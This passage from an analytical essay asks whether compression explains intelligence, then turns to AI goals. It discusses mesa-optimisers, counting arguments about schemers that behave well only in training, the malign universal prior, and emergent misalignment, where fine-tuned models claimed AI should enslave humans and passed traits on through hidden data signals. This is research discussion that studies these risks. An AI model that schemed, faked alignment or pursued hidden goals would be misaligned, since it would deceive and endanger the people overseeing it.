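If S takes 1,000 bits from scratch and 300 bits given P, the difficulty is 0.3. If P already handles the new situations, the difficulty is zero, and Chollet says the task involves no real generalisation. This makes part of the conclusion true by definition, because the argument excludes every case in which the shortest program succeeds.

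The example with the points is also weaker than it seems. If the point at −0.1 had been false, the short rule would have been right and the nearest-neighbour program wrong. Two points aren't enough to decide which program to prefer, and any learner will be wrong about some possible futures.

Premise 2 depends on what the program has to reproduce. Chollet's program only has to return the right responses, so it can discard the points themselves, whereas lossless compression has to reproduce everything, including details that no past decision depended on. A language model likewise has to predict the questions in its training text as well as the answers, so training pushes it to learn much more than any one task requires. However, the finished weights keep the patterns the model found and lose most of the unpredictable detail.

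Solomonoff's method avoids the problem in another way, by weighting all the programs that fit the data instead of committing to the shortest. Suppose "greater than zero" takes 10 bits to state and "greater than −0.3" takes 14. The first rule gets 16 times the weight of the second, but the second still has a probability of 1/17. When the third point rules out the first rule, the method incurs a loss of about 4 bits and then uses the second.

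In Queloz and Beckmann's formula for how people form mental models, the model should make future data short to describe. Chollet's shortest program would score badly on this formula whenever future data differed unexpectedly from past data. But nobody can measure a code length on data that don't exist yet, so a learner still has to guess from the past. Prequential coding comes closest to such a measurement, but the items it encodes usually come from the same source as the earlier ones.

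Only premise 3 of the objection still stands. A low loss on web text guarantees little about problems unlike anything in web text, even under the theorems about limited learners. How different new problems are in practice, and how much of the necessary knowledge a model has kept, are empirical questions.

Chollet's definition has critics too. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that acquiring skills efficiently is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI, the set of grid puzzles based on the definition, may measure only aptitude for such puzzles.

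### A predictor and a planner

Marcus Hutter, whose prize pays people to compress Wikipedia, does not treat compression as the whole of intelligence either. In 2000 Hutter described an ideal agent called AIXI, which has a predictor and a planner. The predictor is Solomonoff's method, extended to surroundings that respond to what the agent does. It considers every program q that could have produced the agent's observations so far, given its actions. The planner then looks for the plan π that maximises

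Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−|q|</sup> R(q, π)

where 2<sup>−|q|</sup> is the weight that Solomonoff's method gives to a program of |q| bits, and R(q, π) is the total reward the plan would collect, up to a fixed time, if q described the world. A plan can specify different actions for different observations, so it may begin with an experiment and continue according to the result.

In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg turned this into a measure of intelligence. An agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. An agent that predicted perfectly but acted at random would score poorly.

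A Rubik's cube shows the difference between the two parts. A short program can predict the effect of every turn, so an agent with that program has nothing more to learn about how the cube works. But the agent still has to find a sequence of turns that solves the cube, which has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> positions.

The division is less clear for language models, because their training text records many choices people made. To predict the next move in a record of a chess master's games, a model has to do something close to choosing a good move. Pretraining can therefore teach some planning, but its target is the move the player made, mistakes included. To do better than the players in its data, a system needs a way to compare the results of different moves. AlphaZero did this by searching through the consequences of moves suggested by a network and training the network on the results.

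Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence and Chollet's both require more than good compression. Legg and Hutter add the ability to act well, while Chollet adds a penalty for needing a lot of experience. Under Chollet's measure, a system that needed a million games to learn chess would count as less intelligent than one that reached the same level after a thousand.

### More experts and more facts

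A model can also lower its loss on ordinary text without getting better at reasoning. Some of the clearest evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models. In a standard Transformer, each layer has one block of neurons that processes every token after the attention step. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. The total number of parameters determines how much the model can store, while the number of active parameters, those used for a given token, determines how much computation that token receives. In a standard (dense) model, the two numbers are the same.

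Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, explain why extra experts should help more with facts than with reasoning. Suppose a model has to memorise a million arbitrary examples. With 100 experts, the router can send about 10,000 examples to each, so for any one example the model only has to run enough parameters to store 10,000, while a dense model has to run enough to store all one million.

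To study reasoning, Jelassi and colleagues used graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them. The task was to decide whether a path of exactly two links connects two given points. A one-layer Transformer first gathers information about the links into a single vector, which it then passes to an expert. If the vector is too narrow to hold the necessary information, no expert can recover what is missing, however many the layer has. Jelassi and colleagues prove that the required width grows almost in proportion to the number of points. Their proof covers only one-layer Transformers, while real models have dozens of layers.

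Their experiments fit the theory. When models had to memorise phone books with up to three million invented names and numbers, the amount they could memorise depended on total parameters. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. When models had to find the shortest path through new graphs with 50 points, adding experts helped little, and active parameters predicted performance better. In models that the team pretrained on about 65 billion tokens, adding experts likewise helped more with questions about world knowledge than with problems in mathematics or common sense.

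One of their results favours the compression argument. At equal loss on held-out text, mixture-of-experts models recalled more facts than dense models but were about equally good at reasoning, so loss was a fair guide to reasoning across two quite different designs.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found a sharper split between compression and reasoning. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics. As they added experts, the loss on both training and held-out text kept falling, and scores on trivia questions kept rising. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school-level math word problems, rose and then fell, so beyond the best number of experts for this test, models that compressed their training text better solved fewer problems. Models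 trained mainly on Python code showed the same reversal on programming tests.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest two causes. First, reasoning needs a lot of computation per token, and extra experts don't add any if the number of active ones stays fixed. At the same training loss, models that used more experts for each token reasoned better. Second, with more experts, each one trains on less data. If the router uses two of eight experts for each token, an average expert processes about 31 billion of the 125 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion if it uses two of 256. This may not hurt factual recall much, since one expert can store a fact for the whole model. But if several experts need the same method of calculation, each has to learn it from its own share of the text. Reasoning scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per parameter.

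Nakamura and colleagues trained the models further with rewards for correct GSM8K answers. Separately, they had each model answer every problem 128 times and took the most common answer. Both methods raised the scores, but the models with too many experts still scored lower than the others.

Nakamura and colleagues expect that the best number of experts might rise with more training text, because each expert would see more of it. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, found that more experts consistently improved reasoning at all three model sizes they tried. They trained on up to 500 billion tokens, and their largest models had 16 times as many experts as they used for each token. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, that ratio went up to 128. The reversal therefore probably occurs only in models with too many experts for their data.

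It still shows that a design good at storing names and dates can have a lower average loss than a rival that is better at arithmetic.

### Running the same layers twice

Looped Transformers show the opposite pattern. A looped model passes its input through the same block of layers several times, so it performs more computation without more parameters. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) argues that many reasoning problems need a long series of steps but only a few rules. Adding a column of numbers, for example, means repeating one operation.

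The first tests of this used small tasks. A Transformer with a single layer could not add 32 three-digit numbers at all. The same layer, trained to run 12 times in a row, got 99.6 per cent of the sums right, while a model with 12 separate layers got 100 per cent.

The team then trained language models of up to a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. The table gives the models' loss, converted from the published perplexities, and their average scores on three groups of tests. The closed-book questions depend on stored facts. The assignment puzzles, such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", can be solved without outside knowledge.

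| Model | Loss (bits per token) | Closed-book questions | Maths word problems | Assignment puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 2.89 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers | 3.03 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 2.98 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 3.14 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 24 layers, trained to resemble a loop | 2.88 | 12.5 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

The 12-layer model that ran twice compressed text worse than the 24-layer model and recalled fewer facts, but it was better at mathematics and the puzzles. The four-layer model had the highest loss in the table and still did well on the puzzles. The mathematics scores are less consistent. Another version, which looped only its middle layers, had a slightly lower loss than the 12-layer looped model but scored 28.3 on mathematics.

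The 12-layer loop's smaller parameter count doesn't seem to be enough to defend the compression argument, even though having fewer parameters to state makes the model itself a shorter description. The loop has roughly half a billion fewer parameters, which removes about 8 billion bits at 16 bits each. But its predictions require an extra 0.09 bits per token, which adds about 24 billion bits over the training text. On this rough count, the 24-layer model has a shorter total description as well as a lower loss.

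The last row of the table supports the reply better. Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with an extra loss term that penalised differences between successive blocks of layers. The blocks became nearly identical, so one could describe the network as a single block plus small corrections. Its loss was almost the same as that of a model trained without the extra term, but its mathematics score was 7 points higher. One would expect this if the shorter of two equally accurate descriptions generalises better, though nobody has measured how many bits it takes to describe each network.

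At a larger scale, Chen and colleagues compared a looped mixture-of-experts model with one that had about twice as many parameters and was trained with a similar amount of computation. When the looped model ran its middle layers four times, it matched the larger model on two reasoning tests (31.5 per cent against 29.8 on one, and 41.5 against 42.9 on GSM8K) but scored much lower on trivia questions (27.1 per cent against 39.8).

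Writing out intermediate steps has a similar effect to looping. Each written token goes back into the model as input, so the same layers run again on a partial result. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped model can in principle imitate this process. Writing out steps may be why a model can solve problems that need many more steps than it has layers. Pretraining gives a model some practice at this, because people sometimes write down their working, and developers now add much more practice.

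### Rewards for answers that a program can check

After pretraining, developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises with known results or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program marks each one right or wrong. Reinforcement learning then makes the correct solutions more likely and the others less likely. This training rewards correct answers rather than the encoding of human text, so the compression argument would not explain any ability it creates from scratch.

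Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning creates very little new reasoning ability. They measure this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems in 2 per cent of attempts and, after reinforcement learning, solve the first in 90 per cent and the second in none. Its average success rate on a single attempt would rise from 2 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts, however, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only the first.

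Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. During one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the rate of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts fell.

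With enough attempts, a model might reach a correct number by luck, so the team read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Lucky guessing is even less likely in programming, where a solution has to pass many tests.

The trained models' solutions also had high probability under the base model, so the base model could encode them in few bits. That check used only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model, but pass@k supports a similar reading. If a base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, picking out the correct attempt takes 8 bits of information. In this sense, the base model is only 8 bits short of a reliable answer, and reinforcement learning supplies those bits.

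A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This training was next-token prediction on new text, and it produced a gain that the reinforcement learning in these experiments had not.

### Whether the ability was already there

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion. The researchers tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during reinforcement learning. But the model also became unable to solve more and more problems that it once could, so the gains did not show in the total number of solvable problems. When the researchers trained only on the hardest group of problems, the trained model beat its base model on difficult tests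 even with 256 attempts.

Some of these gains may be smaller than they look. If a base model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. Given another 256 attempts at each such problem it had failed, the same model would solve almost a quarter of them without any training.

Studies of the networks' internals give mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning adds anything new. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning at the start of reinforcement learning but had one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that the training changes which answers a model gives, but not how the model internally represents errors in arithmetic. Both may be right, since training could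 add a few new features while leaving most of the network's representations unchanged.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in how well the base models already suited the tasks. It reports that ProRL, an unusually long run of reinforcement learning, kept extending what a model could do on some hard programming problems and unfamiliar tasks, but the gains levelled off on others.

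The survey also repeats the theoretical limit that standard reinforcement learning can't produce an output that had zero probability to begin with. This excludes almost nothing for a language model, because the model gives every token some probability, however small. The practical limit is that training needs an occasional success to learn from. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success and the model makes eight attempts every time it is given a problem, it takes about 125,000 rounds to get one correct answer on average.

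Training on easier problems first can get around this. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model has a 10 per cent chance of getting each one right. It would need about ten billion attempts to solve the problem. If training on easier exercises raises the chance for each step to 90 per cent, the model succeeds on about one attempt in three. The base model could already produce each step, but no feasible amount of sampling would have produced the complete solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering problems this way does take models beyond their base.

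On this view, there is no sharp line between bringing out an ability and creating one. Pretraining makes individual steps likely enough for reinforcement learning to combine them into solutions that a model with only pretraining would almost never produce. Rewards can also build an ability without pretraining, as they did for AlphaZero, which started from random play. But AlphaZero had simple rules and could play as many games as it needed. A network that started by producing random text would almost never write a correct proof, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from.

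### Sutskever's two students

In his November 2025 interview, Sutskever said that models generalise far worse than people, and he described two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first, only more so. He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix one, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second.

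He suggested that reinforcement learning might be partly to blame, because developers choose their training problems with public tests in mind. A model would then do well on those tests but worse than expected on other tasks. This fits the survey's finding that reasoning learned from checkable problems helps much less with general questions.

Sutskever's complaint is close to Chollet's definition, since both compare what a learner can do with how much experience it needed. A person reads and hears well under a billion words before adulthood, while developers train language models on trillions. Evolution may give people a great deal of useful information to start with, but this explains less well how people learn programming and mathematics, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped.

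### The proofs of 2026

Within a year, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. According to Live Science's September 2026 article *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In December, Anthropic posted a counterexample that settled a famous question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*. An internal Anthropic model found the counterexample, and proof-checking software confirmed it.

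These results refute the strongest version of the critics' claim, that a system built on next-token prediction can only repeat or recombine answers people have already given. No training text contained the proofs. But the results don't show that compression alone was enough, because the systems also relied on search and checking.

About 10,000 copies of OpenAI's model worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, which is about a century of continuous work if all of them ran the whole time. Other results needed much less direction. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and had withdrawn three of them over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz added in *New Math from OpenAI*, published the same month, that the model had received about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt, so it made headway on roughly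 one in eleven. A single prompt can still start a long stretch of reasoning.

Code length gives a rough estimate of how much search can help. Suppose a proof takes 3,000 bits to encode under a model's predictions, and 2<sup>2,900</sup> equally probable texts express a correct proof. The model then has a chance of about 2<sup>−100</sup> of writing one on any attempt. Making 10,000 complete attempts raises the chance of success by a factor of about 2<sup>13</sup>, to only 2<sup>−87</sup>. Search helps far more if it can check intermediate results. If the proof divides into ten lemmas, each with a one in a thousand chance of being proved on any attempt, the search needs an average of about 1,000 attempts per lemma, or 10,000 in all.

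Search can therefore close a large gap, but only if the model already gives each step a reasonable probability. The figure of 3,000 bits in this example is low because the model predicts mathematical text well. If all tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary were treated as equally likely, a 1,000-token proof would take about 15,600 bits. The model's predictions reduce this by about 12,600 bits. A search that picked tokens at random would never finish. It is harder to determine how much of a real model's contribution comes from pretraining and how much from later rewards. OpenAI's October model and Anthropic's internal one are unreleased, so outsiders can't repeat Yue and colleagues' comparison between a trained model and its base.

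Human mathematicians also contributed, and some dispute how much. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If a proof follows a route that people had already found promising, the model had less to work out itself. The proof would be no less correct, but it would be weaker evidence that the model can handle something entirely new.

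The proofs also do little to weaken Sutskever's and Chollet's complaint about how much experience models need, because a system can reach results no person has reached and still need thousands of times as much text as a person. Mathematics suits such systems unusually well because its proofs can build on a large written record and software can check them line by line, both during training and when a model searches for an answer. In fields where no program can distinguish good answers from bad ones, rewards and search can't make up as easily for what a model failed to learn in pretraining.

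## What compression implies about a model's goals

The same ability can serve different goals. A chess program that predicts the result of every move can use those predictions to win, or to lose just as skilfully if a programmer reverses its preference. The predictions, and the number of bits needed to encode games with them, stay the same. Formal theories of agents such as AIXI also separate the predictor from the reward, so changing the reward doesn't change the predictor.

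Nobody writes a separate planner for a base model, so any goal it has must come from training. To compress human writing well, a model must be able to model goals, which means predicting what someone with a given goal would do. It is much less clear that it needs a goal of its own, in the sense of steering towards one outcome in many different situations, including those where nothing in the text calls for that outcome.

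### Many authors, one predictor

Suppose half the letters in a newspaper's archive support a new road and half oppose it. A model that assigns equal probability to each side before reading a letter needs 1 bit to encode which side the writer takes. If a model favoured the road and therefore put the probability of support at 80 per cent, it would need 1.32 bits on average. Once the opening lines reveal the writer's side, the best prediction is that the rest of the letter will take the same side. Training on many authors thus rewards a model for representing both aims and penalises it if either aim distorts its predictions.

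The distinction is harder to draw when the model writes. If it continues a campaigner's letter, the new text argues for the campaigner's cause, and if developers connect the model to software that sends emails, the text may have the same effects as a real campaign. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that goals are only a way of describing patterns of behaviour. On their view, if a model's training data shows people pursuing a goal, one can usefully describe the model's output as pursuing a similar goal. They acknowledge that training data may show many contradictory goals, and that nobody knows which will have the most influence in unfamiliar situations.

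### Red doors and red chairs

The training text may also fit more than one aim. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) imagine an agent trained to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and either aim would fit its training equally well.

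The same can happen to a predictor. Suppose the training text consists of 1,000 records of a person walking to a red door, and two models each assign the correct destination a probability of 99 per cent. Their next input describes a room with a blue door and a red chair.

| What the model has learned | Bits for the 1,000 records | Probability of the blue door | Probability of the red chair |
|---|---|---|---|
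| The walker goes to doors | 14.5 | 99% | 1% |
| The walker goes to red things | 14.5 | 1% | 99% |

If a developer used each of these models to choose a robot's moves, one robot would go to the door and the other to the chair. The developer could not predict this difference from the models' code lengths on the training text.

Counting the length of the rule as well can make the problem worse. Suppose it takes 15 bits to state how to recognise red things and 40 bits to state how to recognise doors. The shortest total description then uses the red rule, which is the wrong one. Each record of someone choosing a blue door over a red chair would take about 6.6 more bits to encode with the red rule than with the door rule, so four such records would be enough to make the door rule's total shorter.

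Something similar happened in a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites. An agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end learned to go right instead of going to the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem. A small amount of varied data can therefore separate two aims, provided that it includes situations in which they conflict.

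### Search as a short description

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is for from what it searches for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer looked for a way to do this. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Their argument that training for simplicity could produce such a system runs roughly as follows:

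1. Some tasks require a very complicated policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation.
2. Training tends to favour simple solutions.
3. A search procedure with an objective is a short description of a complicated policy.
4. Training may therefore produce a network that searches.
5. The objective of the search will be one that worked in training, and it may differ from what the developers intended.

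They illustrate the third step with a single long maze. If the route passes 1,000 junctions with three ways forward at each, a list of the correct turns takes about 1,585 bits. A general program for searching mazes might take 1,000 bits, so it would be the shorter description, and it also solves every other maze. If the route had 500 junctions, the list would be shorter than the program.

Training a model on more varied tasks gives a stronger reason to expect it to learn search. Hubinger and colleagues measure the work of finding a good policy in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Suppose training can supply 1,000 bits, and building a search procedure that contributes 20 bits to every task uses 600 of them. With ten unrelated tasks, training can give each task 100 bits of ready-made solution without search, or 60 bits with it, of which 40 are ready-made and 20 come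 from the search. With a hundred tasks, each gets 10 bits without search and 24 with it, so search becomes the better option.

Web text is varied, and much of it records people pursuing aims. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to reason about people's choices could use the same machinery to make its own. But a model that predicts many authors can be described in fewer bits if it keeps one search procedure separate from any particular aim. If the procedure takes 10,000 bits to state and an aim takes 50, one procedure shared by 1,000 authors takes 60,000 bits including their aims, while a separate procedure for each author would take about 10 million. Compression therefore gives some reason to expect search inside a language model, but with an aim that is inferred from the text and changes from one author to the next. A fixed aim is more likely to help in reinforcement learning,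 which rewards results.

Search also takes time. Hubinger and colleagues expect pressure towards short descriptions to favour learned search, but pressure towards fast computation to favour ready-made rules. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how long it can search unless it writes out intermediate steps. Gradient descent must also reach the search procedure through small improvements, and a partly built one may be useless. In Shaw and colleagues' experiments, training failed to find a short solution even when the loss rewarded one, so the fourth step is far from certain.

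Belrose and Pope doubt that we could predict much about a model's behaviour from an internal objective, even if it had one. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes operation plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the system would find ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than blackmail the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits. The example is a good reason not to assume that every internal score reflects a coherent goal, but it is less reassuring about safety, because patients would still go untreated.

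### Counting possible goals

Another argument moves from the number of possible goals to the probability of a bad one. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, sets it out for schemers, which are systems that behave well in training only as a means to a later end:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training.
2. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well now would help it to achieve that goal later.
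3. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that score well.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing, in which the many ways of becoming a schemer only make the possibility worth taking seriously.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function that fits those 992 examples can give any of 19,999 answers to each remaining problem, so almost every such function is useless on new problems. Yet the network learned to solve new problems. Another team showed that networks can represent the useless functions by deliberately training networks that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Training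 evidently doesn't pick at random among all the functions that fit.

One commenter replies that Belrose and Pope should count programs instead of functions. Among programs of 100 bits, a rule that takes 20 bits to state leaves the other 80 free to take any values, so 2<sup>80</sup> programs follow it. Only 2<sup>40</sup> follow a rule that takes 60 bits. Counting programs therefore favours simple rules, and it correctly predicts that a network will learn addition. This fixes the method, but the result now depends on whether the intended goal takes fewer bits to state than its rivals, rather than on the number of possible goals. In the example of the doors, the intended goal took more bits.

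Belrose and Pope object to simplicity arguments too. If "simple" only means having a short code in a language that gives short codes to likely things, then calling schemers simple assumes that they are likely. They also think the known biases of networks count against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly at a subtle sign that nobody is testing it. Deception also takes extra computation, as the same commenter concedes, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story.

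*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a random straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks its two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random within the circle. A "random goal" is just as undefined until someone specifies how training selects it.

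One reader objected that goals compatible with human survival would be rare under almost any way of choosing goals. The author replied that most possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would produce no legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. We can't judge how likely a model is to have such goals from their rarity among possible goals unless we also know how its goals are selected.

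The selection process for a base model is at least partly known, and description length gives a tentative reason to think the model isn't a schemer. Any good model of the text needs a way to predict it, but a schemer would also need a goal and the reasoning that connects that goal to predicting well. These take extra bits and save none on the training text, so compression should disfavour them. The exception would be a program in which an agent pursuing the goal produces the predictions, because the goal would then be part of how the program predicts text.

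### Agents inside the shortest program

In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the ideal compressor might contain exactly this kind of program. The post is about the universal prior, the weights that Solomonoff's method gives to programs before it sees any data. Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, develops the argument, which has five main steps:

1. The universal prior favours short programs, however long they take to run.
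2. Some very short programs simulate entire universes.
3. Beings with aims of their own may evolve in some of these universes.
4. Such beings could work out that their universe is a short program, and that people elsewhere might rely on the universal prior for important decisions.
5. By controlling whatever part of their universe serves as the program's output, they could predict those people's data correctly until a decision that matters to them, and then give a false prediction.

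The second step is more plausible than it sounds. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton whose very simple rules can produce complicated patterns. Xu guesses that these rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction for reading the output might fit into about 16 bytes. An honest program that predicts what a person will type may be longer than expected, because it has to describe our universe and then locate one keyboard in it.

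The beings can also ignore most of the data they might have to predict. Xu supposes that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours theirs, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases multiplies the beings' influence by a billion to a trillion, which is equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

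Solomonoff's method would still have no aim in this story, because it would only add up the weights of programs. The beings inside one of those programs would have aims in the full sense, and the method would output their choices as predictions.

Xu argues that a program which predicts honestly and then cheats doesn't need to contain instructions for cheating. It only has to specify the universe in which the beings evolve, and they think of cheating themselves. This is Xu's answer to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that only predicts honestly.

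A more serious difficulty is that the beings must simulate other universes to influence a decision, and they might prefer to use those computational resources for something else. In a later discussion under the post *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano argues that they could try it using few resources. They could decide at random whether to make the attempt, with a 1 per cent chance of doing so, which would reduce their program's weight by only 7 bits. A critic replies that the beings can't know which part of their world serves as the output, so their guesses would be no better than chance. Christiano answers that they could control many possible outputs at once and ignore those that nobody could control.

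*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a deeper objection. Beings inside a program could influence predictions made with the exact universal prior, but they couldn't work out what it would do by simulating someone who uses it, because no program can compute it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but they couldn't influence its predictions. A practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that has to simulate a universe before making its first prediction is extremely slow. A commenter replies that control may not require an exact simulation, just as an expert who advises a government can guess what will impress it without simulating it.

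The theorem bounding the regret of Solomonoff's method limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Suppose an honest program of 1,000 bits predicts the data almost perfectly. The method's total loss can then exceed that program's by at most 1,000 bits. Each time the method gives the truth a probability of only one in a thousand, it loses about 10 bits, so it can make at most about 100 such errors, however long the data. The method can therefore have a low total loss and still make a few disastrous predictions, of which the beings would need only one.

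The argument doesn't carry over directly to language models, because a network that has to predict a token in a fixed number of layers can't first simulate the evolution of life. A time limit of the kind Finzi and colleagues use would also exclude any program that did. The argument is better taken as a warning about the ideal, since a method can have Sutskever's guarantee of getting the most out of its data and still be unsafe to rely on.

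### From insecure code to bad advice

Fine-tuning experiments provide more direct evidence about real models. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

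Description length offers one explanation. A base model has learned to predict malicious and careless authors along with all the others. If it expects one author in 1,000 to be malicious, selecting such an author takes about 10 bits. Behaving maliciously only when writing code requires a further condition, which might take 5 more bits. As in the maze with only red doors, both rules fit the training data equally well, but the rule of behaving maliciously everywhere is shorter.

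Two results fit this account. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found broad misalignment easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested 29 training schedules on one model and one kind of data. None produced better behaviour on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss.

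*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on harmful data, one each on medicine, finance and sports. The models gave eight answers to each of 168 prompts about other subjects, and 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of their answers, respectively, were misaligned. The study also used ten pairs of answers written by the medical model, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In nine of the ten pairs, fine-tuning on finance or sports made the misaligned answer more probable relative to the aligned one, just as fine-tuning on medicine did. Harmful advice on the three subjects evidently has something in common that models can learn from any one of them. This shared structure in character is comparable to the shared structure that lets a model trained on brackets learn English faster.

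Li and colleagues found that this structure doesn't extend equally to all prompts. They compared the original model's representation of each test prompt with the average representation of the fine-tuning prompts. The further away a test prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts individual answers, because the team averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer where the relationship was strongest. Still, the correlation was close to zero (−0.07) for models without the harmful fine-tuning.

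The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content, the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. In one model, the internal directions associated with misalignment were similar after medical and financial fine-tuning (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but unrelated after medical and insecure-code fine-tuning (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.28 per cent. A single malicious character, brought out by every kind of harmful data, would not explain these differences.

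Two other papers show how much the measurements depend on the length of answers and prompts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found at first that a few good examples could undo the misalignment almost instantly, but much of this effect came from differences in answer length. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) examined whether mixing harmless examples into the fine-tuning data prevents the misalignment, as it should if those examples rule out the broad rule. Earlier studies had disagreed, and the researchers traced much of the disagreement to the standard test, whose results change considerably with the length of its prompts.

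Traits can also spread through data that looks harmless to people. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it generate number sequences, and removed those containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. Reading the training data is therefore not enough to tell which character a model will learn.

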